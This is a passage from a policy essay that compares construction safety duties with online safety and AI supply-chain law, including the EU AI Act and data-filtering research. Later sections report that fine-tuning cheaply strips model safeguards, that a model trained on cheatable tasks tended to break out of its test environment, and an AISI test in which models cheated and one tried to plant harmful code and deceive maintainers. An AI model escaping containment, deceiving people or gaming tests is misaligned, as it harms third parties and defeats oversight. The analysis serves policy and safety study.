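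Woods and Perrin drew on the law about visitors to buildings as well as on the 1974 Act. The 1974 Act appealed to them because its general duties are short and have outlasted decades of change in the workplace, without Parliament needing to pass a new law for each new machine. Under their proposal, a company would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to its users. It would measure the harm, act to reduce it and measure again. A regulator would check whether the harm was falling, and would judge the system rather than individual posts.

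They did not use CDM, and its division of duties among several firms would not have helped them much, because one company usually designs, runs and alters a social network. That company can also remove a dangerous feature the day after discovering it, which an architect can't do once a building is finished.

The lawyer Graham Smith made the best objection to the comparison on his blog, Cyberleagle. Safety law mostly deals with physical injury, and nobody loses anything of value when a shopkeeper hammers down a nail that people trip over. But speech that distresses one person may be useful or important to another. A company facing a vague duty to prevent harm and the threat of a large fine would probably remove too much. Woods and Perrin replied that the duty they proposed concerned design, so a company could, for example, slow the spread of posts or change what it recommends without deleting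 anything. This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to decide which effects of speech count as harm before anyone can measure them.

### What Parliament kept

The government's *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019 adopted the idea of a single statutory duty of care. The draft Bill that ministers published in 2021 replaced it with separate duties. Carnegie UK argued unsuccessfully for a general duty to underpin them.

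The Online Safety Act 2023 begins by stating that services should be "safe by design", but this is a statement of purpose, and a company cannot be fined for breaching it alone. The enforceable duties are more specific. A service on which users share content must:

- assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content or use the service to commit certain crimes;
- assess the risks to children, if children are likely to use it;
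- take proportionate measures, in how it designs or runs the service, to manage those risks;
- reassess the risks before it makes a significant change to the service.

Much of the original proposal remains in this list. The last duty resembles regulation 9 of CDM 2015, which also applies when a designer modifies a design. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But a company that adopts all the relevant measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met the duty, even if it knows of another cheap precaution. An employer who knew of such a precaution would normally have to take it under the 1974 Act's general duties.

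Free speech was the main reason for the narrower scope. The Bill had included duties about content that is legal but harmful to adults, and ministers removed them in November 2022 after critics said they would lead to censorship. The largest platforms must instead offer adults tools to see less of certain material, such as posts that encourage eating disorders.

A general duty is easier to apply to workplaces because almost everyone agrees that a broken back is a harm, and because inspectors have long experience of what good employers do. A general duty for online services would have left a regulator to decide what counts as harm, and it was reasonable for elected politicians to keep that decision. As a result, though, the Online Safety Act has no general duty to cover what its lists leave out. In construction, prosecutors can use section 3 of the 1974 Act where CDM's detailed rules fall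 short, as they did in the Corniche case. If a platform recommends legal posts about extreme dieting to an adult, Ofcom can check whether the company offered a filter, but it cannot require the company to make the recommendations safer for adults who never turn the filter on.

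## How AI law divides duties between developers and later users

A general-purpose AI model often passes through several firms before it affects anyone, whereas a social media company usually designs and runs its own service. Suppose a developer trains a model, and a software firm uses it to build an office assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents. A French retailer buys the assistant for its staff. One of its managers finds that the assistant can also rank job applicants, and uses it to cut 400 applications to 20. One of the 380 rejected applicants wants to know why she didn't get an interview.

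Each firm knows a different part of the answer. Another firm may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the firm's own data.

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the training methods and its own test results | The model, and the terms on which others may use it |
| Firm that adapts the model | The data it adds, and how the model then performs | How the model behaves |
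| Firm that builds a product | Its own instructions to the model, the software it connects, and customers' complaints | What the product lets the model do |
| Deployer | The people the system affects, and often what happens to them | Whether to use the system, what for, and how closely staff check it |
| Person affected | Usually only the decision | Very little, except by complaining or suing |

The developer's position also depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own computers and sells access over the internet, it can quickly change the model for everyone or cut off a customer. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor or recall those copies. Some companies have several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

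### Why each firm looks to the next

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon" beyond which a firm can't see the rest of its supply chain. For example, a retailer may know the software firm behind its AI assistant well but have no idea whose model the assistant uses. The paper analyses how these chains work but doesn't measure how far along them firms can see.

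*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not learn of a risk that arose earlier in the chain. The developer might have found that its model marks down applicants with career breaks, and kept the result confidential. It might never have looked for the problem. Or the risk might come from a combination, for example if the software firm told the assistant to prefer short documents, which penalises people with long careers. This last kind of risk is the hardest to catch, like the one created by the sports hall's fan and rooflights.

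The paper proposes to divide responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That is sensible, but the four tests can assign responsibility to different firms. For example, the developer knows most about the model, but only the retailer decided to use it on job applicants.

Engineers' views make the problem worse. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that ask them to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many thought this was beyond their power or wasn't their job, and that some of the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but it resembles what the Grenfell inquiry found at Rydon, which assumed someone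 else was dealing with fire safety.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which firms keep few records and can plausibly blame each other. One of its examples suggests regulators still have options. The US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million after it transmitted robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo did not make the fake voice, but telephone companies already had duties to check where calls come from.

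*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further, identifying nine conditions under which it considers accountability for AI impossible, including systems too opaque for anyone to trace a cause and gaps between organisations. "Impossible" is too strong, since courts regularly divide blame among several firms on incomplete evidence. It is harder to determine how often the gaps defeat a real claim. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers still have relatively little documentation of which organisations supply which.

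### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. The "provider" of either is whoever puts it on the market under their own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the office assistant, which is a system.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to:

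- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

*Annex XII* lists the minimum information that developers must give product firms. It includes the tasks the model is for, the uses the developer permits, the model's size and structure, how to connect it to other software, and where the training data came from. It does not include the developer's test results. A product firm can still argue that it needs them for a "good understanding" of the model's limitations, but the Act also protects the developer's trade secrets.

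Developers that publish a model's weights and other key details under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

*Article 55* requires the developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from their development, release or use. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. This is the main provision that requires them to make a model safer rather than document it. Bias in the retailer's ranking of one batch of applicants would hardly count as a systemic risk, but the same bias in thousands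 of employers' software might, because the definition includes effects on fundamental rights that spread along the value chain.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first step.

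Product firms can also complain to the European Commission if a developer breaks the rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to give their names and supporting reasons. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small firm whose only product depends on the developer's model may still choose not to complain.

### When a later firm becomes the provider

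Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists choosing among job applicants as a high-risk use. The retailer in the example would therefore take on a provider's duties, probably without realising it, by turning an email assistant into a recruitment tool, even if it changed no code.

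The provider's duties include managing foreseeable risks. It must first eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain, and finally inform the deployer. The general principles of prevention follow much the same order.

The software firm would stop being the provider of that particular system, but would have to help the retailer. An amendment in July 2026 clarified that this means providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the firm owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of sale may be enough. The retailer would then have all the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to perform them.

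Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the firms that supply its components, including AI models, what information and help they will give. That could fill some of the gap, though a retailer has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out another difficulty, that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to identify.

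### The one-third test

Article 25 concerns AI systems, and the Act does not specify when a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) therefore propose that the firm becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

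If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning it on a few thousand business emails might use 6 × 10²¹, less than 1/3,000 of the threshold. If the firm modifying the model doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. In this example, the developer's secrecy would make the firm's threshold six times lower.

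The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. It shifts responsibility at that point because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect systemic risk. A firm whose modification reaches the threshold generally has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the firm also takes on the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

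The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger the change creates. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. A firm could do something similar to a much larger model with far less than a third of the computing used to train it originally. The European Commission could respond that the one-third figure is only indicative and that a significant change in systemic risk is enough. Yet its *General FAQ* presents one third as the dividing line, while adding that the guidelines don't bind the courts.

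OpenAI held the weights throughout that experiment and sold the fine-tuning as a service. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so in such a case the developer might count as the modifier.

### What deployers must do, and when

If the retailer had bought software sold for recruitment, it would be a deployer, with the lighter duties in Article 26. It would have to follow the provider's instructions, give competent staff the authority to oversee the system, and make sure any data it controls is relevant and representative. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it was using the system to help make decisions about them.

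Article 26 also requires deployers to report problems to providers, who might otherwise never learn how their systems perform in use. A deployer that has reason to think a system is creating a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately.

None of this helps the applicant yet, because an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, less than a week before the original deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

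| Duties under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain kinds of AI | In force since February 2025; bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
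| Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026; some providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
| Providers' and deployers' duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, including Articles 25 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 |

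For now, the developer must explain its model to the software firm, partly to support the high-risk duties, but those duties do not apply to anyone. Other laws, including those on discrimination and personal data, still apply.

National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will eventually share supervision. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. In the retailer's case, national authorities would normally supervise the recruitment tool, while the AI Office would supervise the model inside it.

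### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation for injured people. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Suppose a health app built on a general-purpose model tells a diabetic to take far too much insulin. She can claim against the app's maker, and also against the model's developer if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. When both are liable, either may have to pay her the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other.

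The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions. A patient could find it difficult to prove where the fault lay, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence isn't available if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

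The directive has large gaps, however. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job interview. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a wrong dose is merely bad information from software that was working normally. A court could well reject that argument for a health app, but the point is unsettled. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a second proposal, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

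### California and New York

The leading American state laws focus on the largest developers and the worst outcomes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

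SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

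SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Both laws let the developer decide much of what its framework contains. They put no duties on the firm that builds an office assistant or the business that uses it. Someone harmed by a chatbot's medical advice has to rely on older law.

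### The suits against OpenAI

The most prominent use of that older law is against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may have to consider many of the same claims.

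The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Other claims concern AI agents that acted against their users' intentions or committed computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

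The states say these harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The incidents may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the campaign group Common Sense Media has said some of its protections don't work as intended.

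OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also quotes its offer to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". When discussing rogue agents, OpenAI said its review had found nothing close to an incident discovered in July, when an AI agent hacked into another AI company.

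The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations. Even if the states win, the cases may show little about how to divide blame along a supply chain, because OpenAI both trains the model and sells ChatGPT to the public. A company can also avoid a claim based on misleading promises more easily than a duty to make a product safe, because it can promise less.

### Britain

The UK has no general AI statute. Its clearest new division of responsibility between developers and users is in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat will generally not be criminally liable for how it drives, and the company behind the self-driving system will be accountable to the regulator. Parliament could shift responsibility in this way because the Act covers one kind of product doing one task.

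HSE relies on existing law to regulate AI at work. It says the 1974 Act applies to AI as it does to any other technology, because the Act sets goals without prescribing technology. A warehouse that uses AI to direct forklift trucks must assess the risks, including cyberattack, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. Its workplace safety powers would do little for the rejected job applicant, whose complaint is about unfairness.

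Developers may have duties too. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records a government answer that section 6 of the 1974 Act, which places a duty on those who make and supply equipment for work, applies to AI and machine-learning software. The government also said that the law prescribes no particular tests, so the designer or supplier must develop tests good enough to demonstrate safety.

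That would be a broad duty if it covered general-purpose models, but a ministerial answer doesn't bind a court. The software inside a forklift truck clearly counts as part of work equipment. A chatbot that a warehouse manager opens in a web browser fits section 6 much less well, and if the model runs only in a data centre in Virginia, it is hard to say who has imported it.

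## Whether design-stage duties fit AI developers

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* covers the use of AI on building projects. Nisbet and Zhang (2026), in *Operationalising Health and Safety Regulations Through Design Science Research*, looked at how to make rules like CDM 2015 easier to apply, since many duty holders lack confidence. There doesn't seem to be any literature on whether those duties would suit the companies that train AI models, so the comparison that follows is original and critics have not yet examined it.

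The table pairs the main duties with the nearest thing in AI development, whether or not any law requires it.

| CDM 2015 duty | Nearest AI counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Client: allow enough time and money | The developer's own managers, who set the release date and the safety budget | No customer commissions the model, so nobody outside the company has to agree to the timetable |
| Client: give designers information about the site | Product firms and deployers telling the developer who will use the model, and for what | They usually arrive after training has finished |
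| Designer: eliminate, reduce or control foreseeable risks | Choosing the training data, repairing faulty training tasks, refusal training, filters | The EU's rules for models require this mainly of the most capable ones |
| Designer: report the remaining risk | Documentation for product firms, and published reports on a model's tests | The EU's minimum list for product firms leaves out the test results |
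| Principal designer: check that separate designs are safe together | None | Each firm tests its own part |
| Principal contractor: run the site and coordinate the firms on it | The firm that operates the finished product | The model, the product and the connected software may run on three companies' computers |
| Contractor: supervise and brief workers | The deployer's training and oversight of its staff | The EU's duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 |
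| Principal designer: prepare the health and safety file | Technical documentation and logs | Several firms hold the pieces, which go out of date when the model changes |

The missing client and the missing coordinator matter most, because CDM's other duties depend on them.

### The client and the coordinator

A company that trains a general-purpose model is much like a client under CDM 2015, since it commissions its own product, pays for it and decides when it is finished. A property company that builds an office block before it has a tenant is in much the same position. It is still the client, and it may hold the other main roles too. St James, for example, was the developer, principal designer and principal contractor at the Corniche.

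AI development lacks a client whose interests differ from the designer's. The school that orders a sports hall will have to use the building, which gives it some reason to pay for a better roof. An AI developer that cuts two months of safety testing gains two months on its competitors, while other people bear much of the added risk. CDM 2015 has no real remedy for this. When one company is both client and designer, the regulations put all the duties on that company, so it is clear whom to prosecute, but they don't require anyone outside the company to review its decisions. England eventually added an outside review for tall residential buildings, called Gateway 2.

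The coordinator's role is harder to fill. In the earlier example, the developer's model, the software firm's office assistant and the retailer's hiring process might each look acceptable but together produce an unfair shortlist. Under CDM, a client that doesn't appoint a principal designer takes on that role's duties by default. The software firm is probably the closest match to a principal designer, because it picks the model and connects it to everything else. But it can't see the training data or make the developer retrain the model, so it lacks the control a principal designer is expected to have under CDM. A coordinator for AI would at least need a right to the developer's test results.

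### Removing a hazard from a model

Most of the familiar AI safety measures rank low in CDM's order of prevention. A warning in the terms of use only works if someone reads and follows it. A filter on a model's inputs and outputs, like a guard rail, leaves the hazard in place.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, goes a little deeper. But as the AI researcher Kyle O'Brien points out, the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can easily undo the refusals by fine-tuning. The developer has only added a barrier, which any user of an open model can remove.

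To remove the hazard at source, the developer would have to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One was trained on all the data. For the others, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on risky biology.

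About 8 per cent of the main training documents contained enough of these terms to count as suspect, and the researchers removed them all. In the last stage of training they compared two filters. The strong filter again removed every suspect document. The weaker one sent suspect documents to a small classifier, a model trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, which restored about half of them. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

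The researchers used a multiple-choice test as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50 per cent (guessing would score 25). The filtered models scored much lower, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

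The evidence is limited because the models were small and a score on harmless questions is only indirect evidence about weapons. A model can also use information it never learned if a person pastes it into the conversation or a search tool finds it. The researchers showed that this happens, and that none of their defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. In this respect, filtering is like leaving the fixed ladder off a building, which stops people who would have climbed up on impulse but not those who bring their own ladder.

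Undoing the filter is also cheap. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack would take close to ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. An architect who replaces a fragile rooflight with a strong one doesn't have to worry that someone will cheaply reverse the change. But the estimate applies only to an attacker who already has the right texts and knows how to fine-tune a model. These may be harder to obtain than the money, and a novice, the person the safeguard is mainly meant to stop, may have neither.

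Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment used protein models, which learn from protein sequences and which developers typically release with open weights. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved at predicting the effects of viral mutations only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones, although the margin of error is wide. But the loss was uneven across virus families, and fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $80 or less, even in the largest model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that took part in the work, calls filtering effective and selective "but not necessarily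 durable" in its summary.

Other studies have used different proxies for dangerous knowledge. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, targeted medical knowledge and filtered individual tokens, so that the model could still learn from the rest of a document that contained a risky passage.

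According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is a serious limit, because many people's worries about AI concern how a model behaves, and there is no distinct set of documents to remove for that. The closest thing to a source of bad behaviour may be the tasks on which developers train their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that faulty tasks, such as those a model can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. When the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for cheating, misconfiguration and other faults.

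As an experiment, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model was inclined to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the company's public models tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Repairing a faulty task is therefore fairly close to elimination in CDM's sense. It takes time and money but, unlike deleting biology papers, removes nothing that an honest user wants.

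A duty like regulation 9 would probably require a developer to do some filtering before publishing a capable model's weights, because filtering takes little compute and the developer can't add safeguards to the copies afterwards. It is less clear whether the duty would require filtering for a model that stays on the developer's own computers. Filtering would make the model less useful to doctors and biologists, and the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Even so, a developer could not skip filtering just because it already had a classifier, since regulation 9 puts eliminating a risk ahead of controlling it.

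### Where a model differs from a building

A general-purpose model is made for many uses, like a rooflight sold in a catalogue, rather than for one project, like the design of a building. This difference affects only which duty lawmakers should copy. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which applies to those who make equipment for work, suits an AI developer better than regulation 9 does, because it covers testing and risks discovered after the sale. Regulation 9 suits a firm that uses the model to build a product such as an office assistant, because that firm knows roughly who will use it. A company that both trains a model and sells a product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, would owe both duties.

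It is also much harder to foresee what people will do with a model than what they will do on a roof. A developer that had to predict every use would either fail or never release anything. But a developer can foresee a risk without foreseeing the use, just as the architect can foresee a fall through the rooflight without knowing who will step on it or why. Two AI companies have identified risks without needing to know who the customer would be. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in 2025 that it "could not rule out" a new model significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make weapons. OpenAI, as a precaution, treated one of its own releases as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

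This reply is weaker for harms that depend on local details. A developer can foresee that employers will use its model to rank job applicants, but not every instruction that a software firm will add, such as one to prefer short documents. The firm that writes those instructions is responsible for the risks they create.

Deliberate misuse also complicates the comparison. Safety law is mostly about accidents, and regulation 9 requires an architect to consider the safety of someone cleaning the roof but includes little about burglars. CDM 2015 does address intruders elsewhere, by requiring the principal contractor to keep unauthorised people off the site. Some harm from AI, however, involves no misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July 2026, warns that harm can also arise when a capable agent takes unintended action while doing its job.

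Misuse does, however, change how effective each safeguard is. A barrier may stop 99 per cent of accidental falls, but an attacker will look for the 1 per cent of cases it misses. A safeguard that someone can remove for $50 may deter the curious but will not stop a determined group. Warnings are the least effective, because someone who wants to cause harm is unlikely to follow them. If anything, this strengthens the case for CDM's order of preference, at least where a developer can remove the hazard.

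The disproportion test needs a probability, and for the worst harms from AI nobody has a good one. Suppose that filtering would cost a developer £2 million, and that it would prevent some small chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. At HSE's £2.264 million per death, the disaster would cost:

10,000 × £2,264,000 = £22.64 billion

With HSE's factor of 10 for high risks to the public, the developer must filter if doing so lowers the chance of disaster by more than:

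£2 million / (10 × £22.64 billion) ≈ 1 in 113,000

With the factor of 2 for low public risks, the figure is about 1 in 22,600. It isn't obvious which factor applies to an unlikely catastrophe. Informed people could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to spend up to £226 million, and at 1 in a million, only about £226,000.

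The best reply is that construction manages without good numbers too, because inspectors mostly rely on recognised good practice. If the burden of proof fell on the defendant, as it does in British safety law, the developer would have to show that the chance was below 1 in 113,000, or whatever the figure turned out to be. This reply is only half convincing, because it depends on good practice already existing. Builders have had a long time to learn how to make a roof safe, whereas AI developers are writing the standards for their own models while competing to release them. If a regulator adopted those standards, the industry would be judged by rules it wrote itself.

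The last difference is that a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every customer in an afternoon, even after release. If its duty ended with the design work, as a designer's does under regulation 9, it would have no duty to fix problems when it was best able to. The developer would need a continuing duty, stronger than section 6's duty to pass on new information. Each change should also count as a new design, as it does under regulation 9, because an update can cause faults in a product that a software firm tested the week before.

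Released weights are different, because the developer can publish a warning or a better version but cannot make anyone act on the warning or switch to the new version. The comparison with an architect is rather loose for AI in general, but it fits open models quite well, because anything that only the designer can do has to be done before the handover.

### Developers or users

People who want the law to concentrate on developers usually start by arguing that developers control things that deployers cannot. Stephen Casper, who helped to lead the *Deep Ignorance* study, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim now looks too strong, given the $50 attack, but no deployer could have filtered the training data.

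The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made the political version of the argument in a 2023 brief on the EU's AI Act. It wanted the rules to cover the original development of general-purpose models as well as their later uses, and it objected to letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The objection was reasonable, because under the Act as passed, a software firm may be able to end its duty to help the retailer with one sentence in its terms of sale.

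On the other side, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that lawmakers should regulate applications, not the technology. He was opposing a Californian bill on large AI models, which the governor later vetoed. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If the law blamed motor manufacturers for bombs, he thought, they would stop making motors or make only feeble ones.

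The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of this argument the same year in *AI safety is not a model property*. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on who sends the email and to whom. A developer that tried to make such requests safe inside the model would have to block much ordinary work.

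This argument is persuasive about emails, and it is right about the retailer, which alone decided to use an office assistant on job applicants. But the developer may still have a duty. Ng's motor manufacturer still has to make sure that the motor doesn't electrocute people, and section 6 would require this for any motor meant for use at work. Some dangers come from the motor itself and others from the bomb someone builds with it, and the same distinction applies to a model. If a model deceives people whenever a task gets difficult, a deployer can keep it away from sensitive work but cannot repair it.

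CDM 2015 gives each party a duty limited to what it can do. For AI, this is better than placing the whole duty on either the developer or the deployer, since the developer knows the model and the deployer knows the people it affects. The risk is that each firm relies on another to ensure safety, as happened at Grenfell with fatal results for residents, and AI has no principal designer to notice when this happens. A developer's duty would also require someone to inspect training decisions before anything went wrong, and construction regulators rarely inspect designs that early.

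### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 AISI was testing seven AI models on a hacking challenge that required them to find protected data on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The Record reported that such incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment across the industry.

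CDM 2015 would not apply, because this was not construction work. (HSE also could not have prosecuted AISI under the 1974 Act, because the Act's criminal penalties don't apply to government departments.) But the people involved had divided the work much as people on a construction project do.

AISI decided to run the test, wrote the task and operated the machines, so it would have been the client and a contractor. It would probably have been a designer as well. HSE's *Designers* counts commercial clients as designers if they get actively involved in design work, and AISI altered the product by deliberately giving the models internet access and switching off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

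AISI had reasonable grounds for both choices, because the models needed to download tools and a test with the filters on would have understated what they can do. As the client, though, it would have had to make suitable arrangements to protect anyone the work might affect, including strangers. It already used finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations, so it would struggle to show that they weren't reasonably practicable in this one. Some of the prompts were also set up wrongly, which led the model to infer that no permitted route to the answer existed. AISI's monitoring didn't pick up the unusual traffic until 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs live.

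It is harder to say whether AISI should have foreseen the behaviour. It had not expected anything so severe, but on 21 July it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Although cheating in a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, the finding was a good reason to check where the unintended routes led.

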